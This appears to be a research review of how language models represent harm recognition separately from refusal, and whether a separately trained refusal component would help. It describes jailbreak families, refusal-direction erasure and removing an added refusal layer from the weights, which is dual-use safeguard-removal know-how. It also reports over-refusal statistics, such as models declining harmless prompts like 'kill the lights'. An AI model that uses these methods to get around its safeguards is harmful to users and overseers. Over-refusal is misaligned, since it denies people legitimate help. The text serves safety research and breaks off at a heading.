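# Training refusal separately from harm recognition in language models, and whether separate refusal heads help

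## Refusal, harmfulness and the case for training them separately

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn first to predict text and then to behave as assistants. Part of that later training teaches them refusal, which means declining to do what the user asked. To refuse the right requests, a model must have some way to distinguish them from others. Harm recognition is the model's internal signal that a request or text is harmful, whether or not the model then refuses.

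Language models normally learn to recognize harmful requests and to refuse them through one training process, in one set of weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups reported that a model can recognize a request as harmful and still comply with it. Some researchers have proposed giving refusal its own component, such as a second output layer or an explicit switch, which the harm signal would turn on. Others looked at much the same evidence and proposed tying recognition and refusal more tightly together. The dispute is easy to misunderstand, partly because "decoupling" has at least four meanings in this literature. It also depends on details of how a model produces text, how it learns to refuse and how researchers count its failures.

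### From a prompt to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

Almost all chat models do this with an architecture called the transformer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a stack of layers that pass along one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector begins as a plain lookup for that token, and each layer adds two things to it. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes the vector at its own position. Leaving out some normalisation steps,

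$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{FFN}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. These vectors are the model's activations. An attention block consists of many attention heads working side by side: each computes how much weight to give every earlier position, gathers information in that proportion and writes the result back into the running sum.

After the last layer $L$ comes the output head, a matrix $W$ with one row for each vocabulary entry. Multiplying it by the final vector gives every entry a score, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

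$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W h_L)$$

At this level, a refusal usually means that a word like "Sorry" is the most likely first token of the answer. Because every component works by adding vectors, researchers look for a concept such as harmfulness as a direction, a vector along which the activations vary with how strongly the concept is present. They can steer the model by adding or subtracting that vector while it runs, and see how the answer changes. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from the activations. A successful probe is weaker evidence than successful steering, because a probe may detect information that the rest of the model never uses.

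### How training teaches refusal

The plainest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests $q$, write or generate a safe response $r$ to each, and adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the tokens of $r$ a higher probability. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) states the standard loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(q,r)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(r_i \mid q, r_{<i})$$

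where $r_i$ is the $i$-th token of the response and $r_{<i}$ everything before it. Each token counts separately. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly describes this kind of training as a per-token update, which makes particular features of text more regular in contexts close to the training examples.

Preference training compares whole responses instead. For one request it takes a better response $r^+$ and a worse one $r^-$ and moves the model toward the better one and away from the worse, so the model also gets examples of what to avoid. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on human comparisons and then optimise the language model against its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and works on the pairs themselves:

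$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r^+ \mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^+ \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(r^- \mid q)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r^- \mid q)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the new model close to that copy. For a request for burglary instructions, $r^+$ would be a refusal and $r^-$ the instructions. For a harmless question about locks, $r^+$ would be an answer and $r^-$ a refusal. Developers usually apply the two methods one after the other. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) report in *Refusal Tokens* that, in early trials, they needed a supervised stage before DPO to get the refusal behaviour they wanted.

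Neither loss formula has a term for harmfulness. Both losses score only text, so a model can lower them by using any cue that predicts refusal in the training examples. Harmfulness is one such cue, but the word "kill" is another and is easier to learn.

### Jailbreaks, over-refusal and how to count them

A jailbreak is a way of presenting a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it complies. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, list the main families:

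- adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to the request;
- persuasive rewrites of the request;
- iterative attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising the prompt;
- conversations that approach the harmful point over several turns;
- obfuscation, such as burying the request in a piece of code.

An attacker can carry out most of these through the prompt alone. Someone with the model's weights can also fine-tune the refusals away, and a defence against clever prompts may not prevent this.

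Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, so lower is safer. It depends on both the model and the attack. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports tests that used 200 harmful questions for most attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 82.5% of them under CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a coding task, and to 4% under a ready-made jailbreak prompt. These scores are now out of date, but the gap between them is still a good reason to distrust a single average, and an even better reason to distrust a low rate against attacks that the defender picked.

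How researchers decide that an attack has succeeded also matters. In the 2024 tests, people judged the responses against written criteria. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures refusal rather than harm, by searching responses for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Subtracting that refusal rate from 100% does not give the attack success rate, because a model may produce nothing usable without apologising, or apologise and then help.

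The opposite failure, over-refusal, is declining harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. The standard small test for it is XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including homonyms ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech and violent acts in video games. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a person" is the unsafe counterpart of "kill a Python process", which means to stop a program.

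Röttger and colleagues read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. When asked for good ways to kill time at an airport, Meta's Llama 2 said that it could not promote harmful activities, then offered some ways to pass the time. A phrase search would probably count this partial refusal as a full one. With its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, these figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues attributed the errors to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

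A safety result needs both the attack success rate and the share of safe prompts the model answers, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report attack success between 0 and 0.7% for a small model with a built-in safety switch. With the switch on automatic, the same model answered only about 32% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 94.8% for the original model.

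### Four meanings of "decoupling"

Zhao and colleagues use a version of "How do I kill the lights?" as an example of a harmless question that contains an alarming word. If an assistant refuses to answer it, whether decoupling would help depends on the kind of decoupling.

Zhao and colleagues use the word to describe something they found in models with ordinary training, where harmfulness and refusal lie along two distinct internal directions. This is a claim about representation and involves no new method. It allows two explanations for the mistake about the lights. The harm signal itself may be wrong, so that the model registers the question as dangerous, or the signal may be right and the word "kill" triggered the refusal anyway. A component that acts on harm recognition would repeat the mistake in the first case but have a correct signal to work from in the second.

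Decoupled Refusal Training, the method in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, trains a model to refuse partway through a harmful reply as well as at the start. Refusal still uses the same weights as everything else the model does. The method doesn't help with the question about the lights, because the model makes that error at the first word, and nothing later in an answer about light switches should trigger a refusal.

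Other work separates the decision to refuse from the wording of the refusal. Jain and colleagues put a special marker token in front of every training response, one marker for refusals and another for answers. The decision then appears as a single probability before any prose, and an operator can compare it with a threshold. The operator could raise the threshold until the model answers the question about the lights, but the same threshold applies to a question about killing a person, so the gain depends on how far apart the model's probabilities for the two questions are. The switch in Feng and colleagues' model does a similar job to the marker token, but inside the network. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies the wording. It splits refusals in training data into a stock statement of non-compliance and a rationale, and compares responses that contain one, the other or both.

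The most literal way to separate refusal from harm recognition is to give refusal its own weights, such as an added output layer or an adapter (a small set of weights trained while the base model stays fixed). *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeSwitch, which adds a second matrix $R$ to the output head, so that the scores become $(W + R)h_L$. It does so only when a gate, the rule or classifier that controls the extra weights, predicts an unsafe response. Otherwise the original model runs unaltered. A gated component can therefore avoid adding new over-refusals, but if the original model already refuses a harmless question, leaving the extra weights off won't change that. Fixing those refusals requires changing the base model.

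Han and colleagues call their added matrix a refusal head, but "head" is also the standard term for a transformer's attention units. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) uses "refusal heads" for existing attention heads that support refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies "Refusal Suppression Heads", attention heads in reasoning models that work against refusal. In this report, "refusal head" means a separately trained output layer that makes refusal wording more likely, and "safety attention head" means one of the model's ordinary attention heads that researchers have found, after training, to affect harm recognition or refusal.

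Some attention heads are important for safety, but they do not form a ready-made refusal module. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that disabling a selected few sharply raised attack success on Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) tries to separate safety heads into those that recognise harm and those that carry out the refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) traces which components push the activations toward refusal. By its measure, the ten strongest attention heads account for only 45% of the attention heads' refusal-specific contribution, and it takes 67 to reach 80%. Feed-forward blocks supply 38% of the push at the point of decision. These findings are compatible, since a few heads can be necessary for refusal without contributing most of it. But anyone who wants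 refusal in one place will have to build the model that way.

### The argument for a separate component

No single paper sets out the whole case for doing so. Reconstructed from several, chiefly those of Zhao and colleagues and Han and colleagues, it has four premises:

1. Models hold harm recognition apart from the decision to refuse.
2. Jailbreaks often defeat the decision and leave recognition intact.
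3. A separately trained part can turn recognition into refusal without harming ordinary tasks.
4. That part is harder to defeat than the refusal it supplements.

Whether a model represents harm separately from refusal matters for detecting jailbreaks. If a single signal carried both, a probe for harm would measure the model's inclination to refuse. A jailbreak that lowered this inclination would also lower the probe's reading, so the probe would miss the jailbreak prompts it was added to catch.

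Jailbreaks often leave harm recognition intact, but not always. Zhao and colleagues found attacks that suppressed refusal while the harm signal stayed high, but they also found that persuasive prompts sometimes made the signal indicate a harmless request. Chua and colleagues found that an attack can suppress refusal, harm recognition or both while the model processes the prompt. A gate that checks only the prompt has little to act on when the attack also suppresses recognition. Recognition tends to return once the model is writing the harmful answer, so a gate that keeps checking during the answer would have a better chance of catching the attack.

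Even if both of these claims always held, they would not favour separation. Chua and colleagues start from the same split between harm recognition and refusal, but conclude that models should be trained so that the two rise together. If the connection between them is weak, one can either train refusal separately or strengthen the connection. The case for separate training therefore has to rest on the other two premises, that it interferes less with ordinary use and that it is harder to break.

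Han and colleagues report over 80% fewer harmful outputs on safety benchmarks and comparable scores on question answering, after tuning less than 6% of the parameters. They argue that ordinary safety training biases a model toward refusal on every query, whereas a gated component acts only on queries that activate its gate. The drawback is that any harmless request that activates the gate by mistake also reaches a component built to refuse. Feng and colleagues' model answered only 32% of safe prompts, which shows how serious this problem can be.

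The robustness claim has the least support. Han and colleagues point to resilience against queries unlike those in training, but this is a weaker test than an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows about SafeSwitch can target its gate, and getting past the gate leaves the original model with whatever weaknesses it had before. Feng and colleagues also make this objection, arguing that an attacker can bypass or remove the probe because it sits outside the process that generates the text.

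Separation may even make refusal easier to remove for someone who has the weights, because deleting $R$ from $(W + R)h_L$ restores the original output head without any training. But ordinary refusal is not hard to remove either. According to Zhao and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that erasing the refusal direction from a model's weights can jailbreak it without degrading its usefulness. So where attackers can edit the weights, a component could be harder to defeat than the refusal it supplements and still offer little protection.

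## Whether models represent harm and refusal separately

The argument for a separate refusal component starts from the premise that models represent harm recognition separately from the decision to refuse. However, a single signal seemed enough to explain the best-known early result on refusal.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. According to Zhao and colleagues, later researchers often assumed that the direction represented harmfulness, so that erasing it made the model represent a harmful request as harmless. The way Arditi and colleagues computed the direction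 does not show whether this assumption is correct.

### How to compute a direction, and what it can mix together

The method is called difference-in-means. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation $h(p)$ for each prompt $p$ at one layer and one token position near the end of the prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(p)$$

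To steer toward refusal, they add a multiple of $r$ to the activations. To erase the direction, they subtract from each activation whatever part of it lies along $r$:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}, \qquad \hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$$

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of several thousand, and the harmful prompts averaged $(4, 5)$ and the harmless ones $(1, 1)$. Then $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $r$ to a typical harmless prompt moves it from $(1, 1)$ to $(4, 5)$, where the model normally refuses. Erasing the direction from a typical harmful prompt means subtracting the part of $(4, 5)$ that lies along $\hat{r}$. That part has length $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6.4$, so subtracting $6.4 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $(0.16, -0.12)$.

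Now suppose the first number measures harmfulness and the second measures refusal. Erasing $r$ has brought both close to zero. An experimenter would see the refusals stop, but could not tell whether the model had lost its harm signal, its refusal signal or both. The choice of prompts causes this problem, because the model refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so the two numbers always rose together.

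Prompts that the model gets wrong can separate harmfulness from refusal. Suppose the first coordinate represents harmfulness and the second represents refusal. Harmful requests lie at $(4, 5)$ when refused and $(4, 1)$ when answered, and harmless requests lie at $(1, 5)$ when refused and $(1, 1)$ when answered. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the harmful average minus the harmless average is $(3, 0)$, and the refused average minus the answered average is $(0, 4)$. Grouping prompts by refusal isn't enough without this balance. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares averages over refused and non-refused prompts, but if the refused prompts are also more harmful, the difference still includes some harmfulness.

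### Sorting the model's mistakes

Zhao and colleagues used such mistakes to compare two positions in a chat model's input, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the template around it. The software adds this template, which ends with a few fixed tokens that close the user's turn and, in many models, open the assistant's. Earlier work had looked for refusal in these closing tokens. Both positions have access to the whole request through attention, so the only additional text available at the later one is the template's.

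The experiments used Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion parameters, 2023), Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion, 2024) and Alibaba's Qwen2 (7 billion, 2024). All three are small and old by current standards.

Removing the closing tokens made every model refuse less. On AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3%, Llama 3's from 96% to 58.9% and Qwen2's from 98% to 81.3%. Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that the refusal signal may not form until the model processes the closing tokens. The evidence is suggestive at best, because removing the tokens also makes a prompt unlike those in chat training, and the models still refused most of the requests. Some of the lost refusals were also not harmful answers. For example, when asked for a tutorial on manipulating people, Llama 2 began by discussing magicians.

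The stronger test concerns the activations. At each layer and position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored any other activation $h$ by which average it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A positive score therefore groups a prompt with the refused harmful requests.

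Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last token of a request, models mostly represented harmful requests they had answered like other harmful requests, and harmless requests they had refused like other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the representations of both kinds of mistake instead grouped by whether the model had refused. This change appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. When the researchers repeated the comparison at neighbouring tokens, they found that both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in all three models only at the last token of the request.

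Some of the harmful requests that the models answered came from a different collection, Sorry-Bench, because the models refused almost everything in the other two. The answered requests may have been milder than the refused ones. That could explain why the answered requests resembled harmless ones at the end of the template, but not why they resembled harmful ones a few tokens earlier.

Zhao and colleagues also averaged Llama 2's scores over all layers and compared each prompt's harm score with its refusal score. The two scores rose together on prompts that the model handled correctly, but harmless prompts that it refused had clearly negative harm scores. When the model refuses a harmless question such as "How do I kill the lights?", it therefore seems to represent the question correctly as harmless, and something else, probably the wording, triggers the refusal. Many of the harmful requests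 that Llama 2 answered still had positive harm scores.

### Steering and the reply inversion task

To test whether the model uses this information, Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template, and added each to harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harm direction at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. The harm direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models use harmfulness as one reason to refuse, but that it isn't always enough.

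The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. The activations of refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of answered requests −0.14. The similarity between the two directions is therefore low, but it is larger than chance would typically produce. Two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional space of Llama 2's activations typically have a cosine of around $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or ±0.016.

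Since both directions can produce refusals, they might still be two versions of one refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task to test this. It works by making harmfulness call for an affirmative word:

1. Take a request and append a question that asks whether it could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not.
2. Record the normal reply, which should be "No" for a harmless request and "Certainly" for a harmful one.
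3. Add the harm direction to a harmless request. A direction that carries harmfulness should change the reply to "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusal should leave it at "No".
4. Add the refusal direction to the same request and compare.
5. Repeat the test on harmful requests, this time subtracting each direction.

Adding the harm direction changed "No" to "Certainly" for many harmless requests, and subtracting it changed "Certainly" to "No" for harmful ones. Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the reply at "No". Subtracting it from harmful requests did not change the reply to "No", which it should have done if the direction represented the harm judgement. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with other wordings of the question, but had to adapt the wording to the model because these small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original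 request.

The inversion task provides the best causal evidence in the study because a model that represents a prompt as more harmful answers with the opposite word from a model that is only more likely to refuse. Ordinary steering cannot distinguish the two because both end in a refusal.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, "No" can answer the appended question without declining anything, so the results show that the refusal direction favours negative words more clearly than they show anything about a decision to decline. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the direction as encoding surface-level refusal signals. Second, they added the harm direction only to tokens before the appended question, but added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the closing tokens. A push toward "No" so close to the reply could hide a change in the harm judgement. They used the whole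 input because the refusal direction had almost no effect in Qwen2 when they added it only to the request. That failed attempt is useful evidence, because on comparable tokens only the harm direction changed the model's answer.

The harm directions also varied more between risk categories than the refusal directions did. Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction and a refusal direction for each of several categories. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harm directions for the other categories, and the equivalent figure for refusal directions was 0.89. Subtracting that harm direction from requests in its own category changed every reply to "No". Subtracting the harm direction for political campaigning from the same requests changed only 32% of replies, and subtracting a single average harm direction changed 52%. This is a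 practical difficulty for any component that would rely on one general harm signal.

### Whether token position explains the gap

Zhao and colleagues computed both directions mainly by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. The main difference was the token position at which they read the activations, so the low cosine similarity between the two directions could reflect position alone.

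Part of this objection is wrong. If every activation at the end of the template differed from the activation at the end of the request by the same fixed vector, that vector would appear in both averages and cancel when we subtract one from the other. But the model could still store the same information along different directions at the two positions. In the two-number example, it might use $(3, 4)$ at one position and $(4, -3)$ at the other. The cosine between these directions is zero, even though they carry the same information.

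The way the model's mistakes group is stronger evidence than the cosine similarity that the two positions hold different information. If they held the same information in different forms, a harmful request that the model answered would group with the same kind of prompt at both positions, but it changed groups. The inversion task supports the same conclusion, although its unequal choice of tokens makes the result harder to interpret.

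Later studies also find low cosines between the harm and refusal directions in newer models, but they mostly repeat the earlier design. Chua and colleagues found that the cosine in Llama 3.1 8B peaks around layer 12 and drops in layers 20 to 28, and they report the same structure in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* measures a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction and the one that governs refusal in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. The harm direction separates harmful from harmless prompts very well in that model, with averages about five standard deviations apart. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also finds weak similarity in longer conversations, but its second direction separates successful attacks from failed ones, which only partly reflects refusal. The three studies show that the low cosine is common,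 but they all measure harm at the request and refusal, or its stand-in, after the request, so the difference in position could be a cause.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) holds harm fixed and looks for a direction that separates refused from answered requests. It found one almost perpendicular to the harm direction (absolute cosine 0.06), but this direction barely predicted whether the model would refuse. Its AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a random refused request above a random answered one, was 0.648, where guessing would give 0.5. The harm direction scored 0.640 on the same prompts. Removing single directions, layers or attention heads did not cleanly remove refusal. Disabling the first attention layer eliminated refusals only because the model began to produce strings such as "silly silly noble glorious".

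These results are hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' report that refusal can be controlled through a single direction. They also weaken the first premise, that harm and refusal are separate, if it is taken to mean that each has a single direction. Harmfulness may have its own direction while the decision to refuse is spread over many.

Another way to avoid the problem of position is to test for harm recognition in models that have not yet had chat training. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) trained harm probes on five base models from the Mamba family, an alternative to the transformer that carries information forward in a running state instead of through attention. The probes reached AUCs between 0.89 and 0.99 on a version of XSTest whose prompts were matched on surface features. A probe given only those features scored 0.54 on the largest model, little better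 than chance. Harm recognition therefore doesn't depend on refusal training. However, base models already refuse a substantial number of requests, according to earlier work by Kissane and colleagues cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026).

### More than one direction for refusal

A model could represent harmfulness and refusal separately even if neither had a single direction. But if refusal had several directions, it would be harder to say exactly what the model represents separately from harmfulness.

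Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it to meet three conditions. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, erasing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and erasing it should leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, called cones. A cone consists of every mixture of a few perpendicular basis vectors $b_i$ with weights that are not negative:

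$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

Two directions in a model's activations can be perpendicular and still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the one from difference-in-means, but erasing either one still weakened the other in later layers, because each layer computes new activations from everything it receives. A cosine near zero between the harm and refusal directions therefore does not rule out a strong causal link between them, and Zhao and colleagues' steering results suggest that there is one.

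Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ count as representationally independent if erasing one does not change the cosine between the activations and the other, at any layer:

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{erase } \mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{erase } \lambda}, \mu)$$

They trained directions to come as close to this as possible and found several that still affected refusal. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, erasing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and erasing four or more produced more than erasing the difference-in-means direction alone.

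This is good evidence that refusal has several routes, but little evidence about which of them carry harmfulness. A vector that stopped refusals by removing the harm signal they depend on would still meet all three training conditions. Wollschläger and colleagues did not run an inversion experiment on these directions. They also warn that they trained every direction on the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

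Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, each with a different reason for refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and the directions for safety-related prompts were more similar to one another than to the rest.

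Steering nearly erased these differences. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 200 prompts, divided equally among harmful and harmless prompts that the model had originally refused or answered. With strong steering, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. A few had weaker effects in other models. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. For example, a direction taken from questions about the model's personal life led the model to stress that it wasn't human.

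Erasing directions gave less consistent results. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction in one set of tests, refusals of unsafe requests largely disappeared, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or otherwise unsuitable requests. In a pooled test on harmful prompts, however, erasing the same direction removed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets removed 69.5% to 87.1%. The two results for the safety direction are hard to reconcile, but neither supports the idea that one direction computed from harmful requests captures all refusal.

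Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of active features, to explain why different directions act alike. They found that the refusal types share a core of features, and that many other features are tied to particular topics or styles. They also cite a 2025 report by Yeo and colleagues that sparse autoencoders show harm and refusal as separate sets of features. That supports the finding of Zhao and colleagues, who used a different method but point out that the harm features often correspond to dangerous trigger words and not to harmfulness in general.

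### Refusing for lack of knowledge

If "refusal" directions measured only harmfulness, they should have little to do with a model's reply that it doesn't know something. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something the model cannot know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something unsafe or private. The other two are controls, each of which changes one of these prompts as little as possible but deserves an ordinary answer. Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

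Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for each control from those for its refused counterpart, which gave one direction for refusing from ignorance and one for refusing on safety grounds. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. They also report that between 0.92 and 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction halfway between them, but this follows geometrically from the cosine and adds no evidence. A separate test with probes does add evidence, since it found much more shared information than type-specific information.

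This overlap is evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. A fictional phone number isn't harmful, so whatever the two refusals share can't be harmfulness. The shared part may plausibly represent refusal itself. The overlap could also be a reason to doubt that models have a refusal mechanism specific to safety.

The sharing was uneven, however. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also distinguished ignorance refusals from their controls with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on ignorance refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and that later layers specify the reason. This seems to conflict with the view that the model recognises harm before it refuses. But Son and colleagues read only the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues would also expect to find mostly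 refusal, and the harm signal could already have influenced the model at an earlier token.

A refusal component trained only on harmful requests is still likely to have side effects. If it acts on the part of the representation shared with other kinds of refusal, it may also change how readily the model answers "I don't know."

### Models that reason before they answer

Most of the experiments so far assume that the decision to refuse forms before the model starts writing. But reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and they can reach the decision to refuse during that working.

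In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how far one refusal direction controls such a model. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. They computed the direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then steered against refusal on another 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refused. The table shows the results at the best layer they found.

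| Steering against refusal | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Direction from the end of the chain of thought | Original, held fixed | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Removed | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the request | Written anew under steering | 94% |
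| None | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

The model still refused most of the requests under steering when its original reasoning was kept. Steering worked better when the reasoning was removed, and better still when the model wrote new reasoning while being steered. Yang and colleagues then gave the steered reasoning to the model without steering it, and the model answered 48% of the requests. The decision to refuse or answer therefore depends partly on the written chain of thought and partly on the activations. According to Yang and colleagues, Yamaguchi and colleagues had similarly found in 2025 that suppressing a "caution" direction during the chain of thought made reasoning models considerably more compliant.

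Refusal is also harder to measure in reasoning models. In a set of 50 hand-labelled responses, Yang and colleagues found that searching for stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals. Zhao and colleagues measured refusal rates this way, so anyone who repeats their experiments on a reasoning model will need another measure.

Yang and colleagues tested one small model and steered only along a refusal direction. They leave open whether the harm signal stays intact while the reasoning moves toward or away from refusal. The nearly perpendicular harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS suggest that reasoning models also separate the two, but that measurement alone does not show how the signals interact or how the decision changes over a long chain of thought.

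## How jailbreaks separate recognising harm from refusing

The case for a separate refusal component also assumes that jailbreaks often stop a model from refusing but leave its ability to recognise harm intact. Whether they do depends on the kind of attack, so an average over many attacks is of little use.

### Suffixes, templates and persuasion

Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak on their three small models: adversarial suffixes, prewritten templates into which an attacker inserts a request, and persuasive rewrites. They scored each prompt for harm and refusal, as they had with the models' ordinary mistakes. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero but did not always lower the harm score, while persuasive rewrites sometimes made the harm score negative.

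Zhao and colleagues also used the harm score as a detector, which labels a prompt harmful if its score, averaged over all layers, is above zero. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the detector caught among those that got past the model's refusal, which shows how often the harm signal was still present.

| Model | Suffix | Template | Persuasion | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 93.9% |
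| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% |

Suffix attacks best fit the premise that jailbreaks can stop a model from refusing without stopping it from recognising harm. The suffixes are usually meaningless, so they should have little effect on whether the model recognises a request as harmful. According to Chua and colleagues, Ben-Tov and colleagues found in 2025 that successful suffixes suppress the refusal direction by capturing the model's attention. Template attacks fit the premise in both Llama models, but in Qwen2 the harm signal was missing from almost half of the successful ones.

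The less expected result is in the last column, which covers harmful requests that the models answered without any jailbreak. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, the detector missed more than 40% of them. Many ordinary safety failures in these models may therefore occur because the model doesn't recognise the harm. But some of the requests may have been fairly mild, and Zhao and colleagues warn that zero may not be the best threshold. The detector also correctly classified as harmless between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so its high scores did not come from calling everything harmful.

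### Persona framing, rewriting and code

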